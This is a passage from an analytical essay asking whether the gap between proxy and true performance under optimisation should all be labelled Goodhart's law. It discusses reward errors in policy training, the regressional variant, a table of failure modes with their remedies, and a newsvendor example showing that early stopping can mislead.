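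With accurate rewards, the policy can come to favor the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that this can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They also identify errors that make almost no difference, such as a wrong reward for an answer the policy hardly ever writes. They use this analysis to weight ranking errors by the harm each is expected to do. The weighted accuracy typically predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

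### Is the label useful?

The argument for calling the whole gap a small-scale case of Goodhart's law rests on how general the mechanism is. *Embedded Agency* says that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. Similarly, an estimator with a low average error still differs slightly from the truth, and an optimiser favours the options that this difference makes look best. Heuristics, world models and rewards should therefore all be tested on the options that the optimiser selects, not on a random sample.

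*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list of the four variants, argues that the label already covers too much, because the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law. A coach who picks basketball players by height will not get the best player, because height is an imperfect measure of ability. But if taller players are better on average, even among the very tall, the coach's use of height has not made it a worse measure. On this view, the optimiser's curse is just an unavoidable result of imperfect information.

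That argument works for normally distributed errors, where comparing more options still improves the result. It works less well for rare large errors. Their distribution does not change under optimisation either, but choosing from 1,000 options gave a worse result than choosing from 100.

The stronger objection is that the failures need different remedies:

| Failure | Closest variant | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
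| The optimiser picks options with lucky errors | Regressional | Shrink the noisier estimates more |
| The search enters states unlike its training data | Extremal | Train on the states the search visits |
| The policy adds features that only accompany good answers | Causal | Check the reasons behind the scores |
| The reward barely separates likely answers | None | Spread their scores further apart |
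| Many states tie under exact values | None | Add a tie-breaking rule |
| The regression predicts the mean when the decision needs a quantile | None | Change the regression target |

Someone who treats every row as a case of Goodhart's law may try weaker optimisation, which would not help with any of the last three. A search that stops early because of ties returns no path, and a policy that learns slowly needs more training.

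Varying the amount of optimisation is therefore a useful test. If the true result improves and then gets worse, Goodhart's law is a good description, and stopping early may help. But the test can mislead, because the answer may depend on the starting point. In the newsvendor problem, the optimiser treats demand as certain to be 50. If it starts from an order of 0 and moves up to 50, the expected cost falls all the way, from 200 to 100. If it starts from 100 and moves down, the cost falls from 100 to 87.5 at an order of 75, then rises back to 100. Stopping at 75 would give the best order, but choosing to stop there requires already knowing the right quantile.
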